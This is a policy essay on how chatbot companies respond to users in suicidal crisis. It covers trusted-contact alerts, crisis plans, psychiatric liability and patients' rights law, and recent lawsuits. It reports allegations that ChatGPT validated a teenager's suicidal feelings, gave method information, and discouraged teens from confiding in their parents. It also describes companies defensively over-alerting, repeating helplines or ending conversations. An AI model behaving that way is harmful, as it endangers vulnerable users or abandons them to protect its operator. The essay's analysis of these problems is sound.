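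OpenAI has some good reasons to keep Trusted Contact simple. More people will finish a short form than a long one, and a standard message is less likely to reveal something private. The user can remove the contact at any time, even in a crisis, so the feature is not self-binding. It may be enough for someone who only wants a friend to be alerted. It is less suitable for someone who would accept help from a sister but is terrified of a police visit. That person may name nobody, and then the company has no one to alert.

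### Message my sister, do not call the police

A fuller version could start with the same short form and let users add to it. Dana, the woman in the earlier example who had forgotten that she had named her sister, might write this on a good day:

*I often write that I'm tired of living, and that alone is not an emergency. If I start saying goodbye to people, message my sister. Ask her to ring me and not to turn up unannounced. If she hasn't answered within an hour, try my friend Sam. Do not call the police. Keep talking to me in the meantime, and don't keep repeating the helpline number.*

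The company could store these instructions, show them to the reviewer and include the relevant lines in the alert. It could also ask Dana every six months whether they were still right, which would have reminded her that her sister was on the list.

The company can promise not to call the police itself, but it cannot stop Dana's sister from calling them, and it should explain this when Dana writes the plan. It should also decide beforehand what it would do if Dana wrote that a suicide attempt was under way. If it would make an exception in that case, it must say so at the start, because otherwise the plan would contain a promise the company intends to break.

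Dana might also want to bind herself, so that she could not delete her sister's name during a crisis. A directive that depends on lost capacity would not work here, because a chatbot cannot assess capacity. A milder option is to delay any change by a day. This could be acceptable if the plan leads only to a message to someone she chose, but not if it could lead to force. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. Experience there has shown that any independent check must be fast, because slow legal approval can make a directive useless in a crisis.

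The delay would be dangerous for someone with an abusive contact. A controlling husband could pressure his wife into naming him as her contact. An alert would then tell him that she had discussed suicide, and he might use that to threaten her or to fight her for custody of their children. A more detailed plan would give him more to dictate. One person who rejected self-binding in the British survey explained that "my family are very controlling".

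OpenAI currently notifies contacts when a user removes them, so the wife could not remove her husband without his finding out. She should be able to turn off alerts immediately and without his being notified. A good friend might then still expect to be alerted if something were wrong, but that seems the smaller harm, because the friend can still ask how she is. OpenAI could also easily ask users privately, when they name someone, whether they feel free to refuse that person.

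Isolated users may have nobody to name. They could instead name a service that agreed to it, such as a peer support line that does not send police without consent. Others know someone suitable but assume that asking would burden that person. A company could follow the example of the French peer workers and pay trained people with similar experience to talk with users who want to make a plan, well before a crisis, and help them think of someone to ask.

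## Legal pressure to intervene and legal protection from intervention

A crisis plan records what the user wants, but the company will also consider who might sue it. Dana's plan rules out calling the police. Her family can sue if the company follows the plan and she dies, but she will find it much harder to sue if the company ignores the plan and she loses her job after a week in hospital. Psychiatrists have faced legal risk both for intervening and for failing to intervene since the 1970s, when American courts held them liable for some of the violence they failed to prevent and also gave patients rights against needless detention. So far, chatbot companies mostly face the risk of being sued for failing to intervene.

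### The duty to protect

The best-known case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), arose from a killing in Berkeley in October 1969. Tobriner's opinion sets out the facts as the victim's parents alleged them. Prosenjit Poddar told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at a university hospital, that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore had the campus police detain Poddar, but they released him when he seemed rational, and Moore's superior told staff to take no further steps to detain him. Poddar killed Tarasoff two months after confiding in Moore, and nobody had warned her family.

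California's Supreme Court let the parents sue the therapists. It held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step, and the patient's right to confidentiality did not excuse the therapist from this duty.

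Three justices joined Tobriner in full. Stanley Mosk agreed only in part, because he doubted that professional standards for predicting violence existed. William Clark dissented. He expected patients to stop confiding in therapists, and therapists to commit more people in order to protect themselves.

Most American states now require or allow therapists to act on such threats. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared states that had adopted these laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Other differences between the states could explain the increase, but it is consistent with Clark's argument that patients who fear exposure avoid treatment.

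The *Tarasoff* duty concerns danger to other people. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not told a young woman's parents that she was suicidal. The court thought confidentiality mattered more when the patient endangered only herself. Families can still sue a clinician whose careless treatment contributed to a suicide.

The duty also depends on the relationship between therapist and patient, and it is unclear whether a chatbot company has a similar relationship with its users. Courts may decide this in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge killings.

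### Defensive practice

Clark's prediction about commitment is hard to test directly, but many psychiatrists acknowledge practising defensively. In *A Narrative Review of Defensive Medical Practice in Psychiatry*, Hassanally (2022) uses an English court case to define defensive practice as treatment that doctors think is legally safe even though they may not believe it is best for the patient. In a survey in the north of England, 21% of psychiatrists said they had admitted patients they could have managed in the community. Hassanally also found reports of psychiatrists using mental health law, or the threat of it, defensively.

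Some overall figures are much higher because they include milder defensive practices. *Defensive medicine–related practices among child and adolescent psychiatrists in Türkiye* found that 41.4% practised defensively. It cites a British study in which about three-quarters of psychiatrists had done something defensive in the past month, but this could be as minor as writing excessively detailed notes.

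*Vox clamantis in deserto* (Scognamiglio, Morena and colleagues, 2023) reports that Italian courts hold psychiatrists responsible for their patients' behaviour as well as for the quality of treatment. *Predictors of Defensive Practices among Italian Psychiatrists*, which uses the same national survey as that paper, reports that 153 of 254 psychiatrists admitted to practising defensively. These psychiatrists had less experience than the others (a mean of 12 years, compared with 17) but were no more likely to have faced a complaint. Fear of being sued may therefore affect many psychiatrists who have never been sued.

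Defensive doctors may also avoid difficult patients, which *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* lists alongside unnecessary admissions and coercion. A chatbot company can likewise protect itself by alerting someone too readily or by ending the conversation so that nothing further happens on its service.

These surveys rely on doctors' self-reports and do not measure how many patients were harmed. Liability can also make services safer. OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after it was sued by the parents of a teenager who had died, though other pressures may have contributed.

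### What the lawsuits ask companies to do

The teenager was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal feelings and gave him information about methods. It also alleges that OpenAI's software detected warning signs for months without ever stopping a conversation, even though ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

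These allegations call for different remedies. A chatbot that withholds dangerous information and stops endorsing a user's plans does not override anyone's liberty. But the Raines also want the court to require that conversations about self-harm or suicide methods end automatically, and that parents be told whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. Ending conversations automatically could cut off a teenager who has just admitted hurting herself, and the reporting request makes no exception for children whose parents are abusive. A court could add exceptions, but the case is between a bereaved family and a company, and nobody in it represents the users whose conversations would be cut off or whose parents would be alerted against their wishes.

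OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The number of referrals may help OpenAI in court, much as detailed notes help a psychiatrist, but it does not show that repeating the advice was a good response to someone who was not taking it.

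No court has yet decided who is right. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had combined the Raines' case with 12 others for pretrial work. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that another judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026.

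States have sued as well. Kentucky brought the first state case over chatbot harm in January 2026, against the companion app Character.AI, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reported. Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits against OpenAI.

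The eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deception (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states say OpenAI promised parents and other customers a safe product while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had told it (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The states want civil penalties, damages, and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works and strengthen its protections for users (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

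In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It admits that no system can be perfect, and wants rules for the whole industry instead of just one company. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate the August launch of ChatGPT's teen version. The states doubt that the current version is any safer.

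A deception claim creates less pressure to alert people than the Raines' requests do. OpenAI could address much of such a claim by making ChatGPT's replies safer and its advertising more modest, without contacting anyone about a user.

### What chatbot laws require

California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots and most voice assistants in speakers, but it might cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

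A company may offer such a chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. As part of the protocol, the company must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also publish details of the protocol online. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break.

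From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users, and the office will publish data from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 does not require human review, alerts to relatives or calls to the police, so it puts little direct pressure on companies to override users. But companies must report on protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user." This could require them to block only harmful replies, or to block any conversation about suicide. A cautious lawyer might advise the broader reading, which would encourage companies to withdraw from these conversations.

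The penalties also encourage companies to intervene too much. A company can be sued for leaving out a referral, but no rule stops it from showing the helpline a hundred times to someone who has already declined it. A high referral count could mean that the software catches most people in danger or that it keeps flagging jokes. If the law had applied to Adam Raine's conversations, they alone could have added more than a hundred referrals to the annual count.

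New York also passed a law with similar safety provisions earlier in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states during 2026, though many bills never become law. The tracker sorts them by their main provisions, including harm detection, transparency reports and independent audits, but has no column for a flagged user's right to notice or appeal. Individual bills could still contain such a right, but it is evidently not a major theme.

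### What patients won

American patients gained most of their protections in about a dozen years, beginning in California. The Lanterman-Petris-Short Act of 1967 replaced open-ended commitment with a series of deadlines. Police officers and designated clinicians can hold someone for up to 72 hours if they have probable cause to believe that a mental disorder makes the person dangerous or "gravely disabled", and they must put their reasons in writing. "Gravely disabled" originally meant unable to provide for one's own food, clothing or shelter.

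The hospital can then certify the person for up to 14 more days, and a hearing officer must normally review that decision within four days. Someone who is still suicidal can be held for another 14 days, so the limit for suicidal patients is 31 days. To keep control of a gravely disabled patient for longer, the county must ask a court to appoint a conservator, who makes decisions for the patient for up to a year at a time. The patient has a lawyer and can demand a jury trial.

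In October 1971, two police officers in Wisconsin took Alberta Lessard to a mental health centre. A judge extended her detention after hearing from the officers but not from her, and she had to find a lawyer herself. In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a federal court ruled Wisconsin's commitment procedure unconstitutional. It held that patients were entitled to notice, a lawyer, a preliminary hearing within 48 hours and a full hearing within about two weeks. The state also had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person was mentally ill and dangerous, and to consider less restrictive alternatives to hospital.

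The *Lessard* court also required the examiner and the patient's lawyer to warn patients that they did not have to talk and that anything they said could become grounds for commitment. The ruling bound only Wisconsin, but it influenced laws elsewhere. A chatbot user whose messages may reach a reviewer has an interest in a similar warning.

Kenneth Donaldson's case reached the Supreme Court in 1975. Florida had committed him after he said that someone was poisoning his food, and he had no lawyer at the hearing. He spent nearly 15 years in a state hospital, although he had never proved dangerous to anyone and had received almost no treatment. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, the Court held that a diagnosis alone does not allow a state to simply confine someone who is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom, independently or with the help of willing family or friends. A jury had ordered two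 doctors to pay Donaldson damages. The Court sent that award back for reconsideration, but the case showed that doctors could be sued for holding someone too long.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court decided how sure a court must be before it commits someone indefinitely. Texas had argued for the usual civil standard, under which a claim only has to be more likely true than not. Frank Addington's lawyers wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt, as *Lessard* had required. The Court chose the standard in between, "clear and convincing" evidence. It thought psychiatry was too uncertain to meet the criminal standard, but liberty mattered too much for the civil one. It also reasoned that wrongly releasing a very ill person can seriously harm that person.

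In England, two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, can detain a patient without a judge. The patient can then challenge the detention at a tribunal with a free lawyer, and the hospital has to show that the detention is more likely than not to be justified.

The Mental Health Act 2025 tightens these rules. Clinicians will have to consider how serious, likely and imminent the harm is. The first period of detention for treatment will fall from six months to three. Patients will also be able to choose a "nominated person", similar to a trusted contact, to exercise the rights that now go automatically to their nearest relative. The government expects to take about ten years to put the whole Act into effect.

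### Did the rules leave people untreated?

Soon after *Lessard*, Darold Treffert complained in Wisconsin that patients were "dying with their rights on." Critics like him thought that a rule based on danger made doctors wait until a patient had almost died or hurt someone. Relatives could watch a son starve himself or sleep outdoors in winter and be told that he was not yet dangerous enough to be committed.

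Legislators later accepted part of this criticism. In 1996 Wisconsin began allowing the commitment of some people who could not make an informed decision about treatment and were likely to deteriorate without it. In 2023 California widened its definition of grave disability to include people with severe addictions and people who cannot keep themselves safe or get necessary medical care.

*State Laws on the Court Involvement during Initial Civil Commitment Proceedings* (Lee, 2022) found that, in 36 states, each extra day the law allowed before a hearing was associated with 7% to 10% fewer psychiatric admissions, after adjustment for hospital beds or facilities and community services. Lee warns that this is not conclusive, because the quality of the data was uncertain and the figures included voluntary patients. Since quicker hearings were associated with more admissions, the result doesn't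 support the idea that they prevent treatment, but it also doesn't test the danger rule that Treffert objected to most.

Other researchers found that courts often failed to apply the new rules. In 1992 the psychologists Eric Turkheimer and Charles Parry reviewed studies of commitment hearings and found that lawyers often did little to challenge the case against their clients. A right to a hearing offers patients little protection if everyone in the room assumes the doctor is correct. An appeal against a chatbot company could be just as ineffective if the reviewer spends thirty seconds confirming a colleague's decision.

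### What a flagged user has

Constitutional rights like those in *Addington* limit the state but do not bind OpenAI or Anthropic. If a company's alert leads to a police visit and detention, the user then gains a patient's rights, but nobody has to justify the company's decision to send the alert. The table compares a detained patient with a user whose messages a company has flagged.

| Protection | Detained patient | Flagged user under SB 243 | Flagged user under company policy |
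|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Staff must explain the detention and the patient's rights | The general protocol is public, but the user need not hear about a flag or review | OpenAI tells adults that it may notify their trusted contact, but promises no such notice when it suspects violence |
| Lawyer or advocate | Yes | None | None |
| Hearing or appeal | In nearly all American states, a hearing 1 to 34 days after detention begins | None | OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but describes no appeal against an alert |
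| Time limit | 72 hours for a first hold in California | None | OpenAI keeps safety notes for a limited time |
| Standard of proof | "Clear and convincing" for a long commitment in the US | None | Reviewers judge whether a concern is serious |
| Least restrictive alternative | Widely required, though courts apply it unevenly | None | OpenAI sends contacts a brief message and no transcript |
| Outside oversight | Courts and tribunals | Public referral counts after July 2027 | No regular public audit of alerts |

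The range of hearing dates comes from Lee, who found that only two states required no hearing of any kind before a longer commitment.

Privacy law fills a few of the gaps. In the European Union, people can ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which should normally include any safety note or flag. EU law also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects, but an alert may fall outside that rule if a human reviewer is involved.

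Companies can also change their policies at short notice. OpenAI's promise to warn users before it reviews a conversation for Trusted Contact is valuable, but it is a company policy, whereas a patient in California has a legal right to a hearing.

A flagged user loses less than a detained patient, and a company should not need to hold a hearing before showing someone a helpline number. Users should have stronger protections when a company closes their account, alerts someone outside the conversation, or calls the police.

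### Protections a company could offer

A company could start by publishing its thresholds. It could describe typical cases rather than reveal the exact score at which its software flags a message, since someone might use the score to avoid detection. For example, "I'm tired of living" might lead only to a question, a stated plan for tonight to human review, and an attempt under way to an alert. Dana could then see where her usual remarks fell, and outsiders could check whether the company followed its own rules.

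The company also needs to tell users, preferably beforehand, that a person may read their messages. The MacArthur research on procedural justice suggests that honesty makes an intervention feel less coercive. If a warning would increase the danger, for example because the user has threatened to hurt someone if anybody finds out, the company could delay it. The reviewer should have to record the reason, and the company should still tell the user about the review later.

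The same record should include what the reviewer saw, which milder steps they considered and why those would not have been enough. The 988 Lifeline already asks its centres for something similar after each dispatch. Companies may resist because a written reason can become evidence in a lawsuit, but without one nobody can tell whether the reviewer decided carefully or guessed.

After a successful appeal, the company cannot unsend a message to Dana's sister, but it can restore a closed account, delete a mistaken flag so that it does not affect later conversations, and, if Dana wants, tell her sister that it was wrong. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal. Companies should publish how often appeals succeed, because if none do, the reviewers may not be looking for mistakes.

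Companies could also publish how many alerts they send, to whom, and roughly how many were false alarms. An exact count is impossible because a user who comes to no harm may never have been in danger, or may be alive because of the alert. But besides following up its alerts, a company could have outside clinicians reread a random sample of cases and report how many they would have handled differently. Companies also need to estimate how many cases they missed, because if they published only false alarms, they could improve their figures by ignoring people in danger.

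An independent auditor could produce both estimates. The Raines want quarterly audits, though mainly to check that OpenAI obeys the court's orders. In the earlier illustration, about one in 9,500 of the people whom the less specific detector did not flag would attempt suicide, so an auditor who picked unflagged users at random would have to read the private messages of thousands of people to find one missed case. The auditor could search more efficiently and less intrusively by sampling conversations that came close to the threshold, with names removed, and adding cases that families or users report.

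Companies would have more reason to accept these duties if they gained some legal certainty in return. California gave therapists such certainty in 1985 by limiting their liability under *Tarasoff* to cases where a patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A legislature could similarly protect a chatbot company that followed an approved protocol in good faith, provided the protocol covered users wrongly flagged as well as users in danger. A company might then meet the minimum and stop improving, so the protection should lapse if audits kept finding the same failure.

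### When there is no time

A person in the middle of a suicide attempt cannot wait for notice and an appeal, so psychiatry allows people to intervene first, with a review soon afterwards. In California, someone can be in hospital within an hour, long before any hearing.

Even then, a Californian officer who takes someone for an emergency psychiatric examination must normally give their name, explain that this is not a criminal arrest, and say where they are taking the person. That takes about fifteen seconds. A chatbot can tell a user just as quickly that it is calling for help, and keep talking to them until someone arrives.

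Most cases also leave more time than the objection assumes. OpenAI's reviewers aim to decide within an hour, which is long enough to warn the user and ask a question. Thresholds and crisis plans take no time during an emergency because the company and the user settle them beforehand. Logs, appeals and audits mostly come afterwards.

Warning users about a review could make some of them close the app or attempt suicide sooner. That is a good reason to test different wordings and to allow exceptions when an attempt is under way, but not to keep every review secret.

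If the company had to alert Dana's sister before it could warn Dana, it could write to Dana the next morning: "Last night one of our reviewers read your conversation and messaged your sister, because you wrote that you had been saying goodbye to people. If we misunderstood, reply here and someone else will look at the decision."
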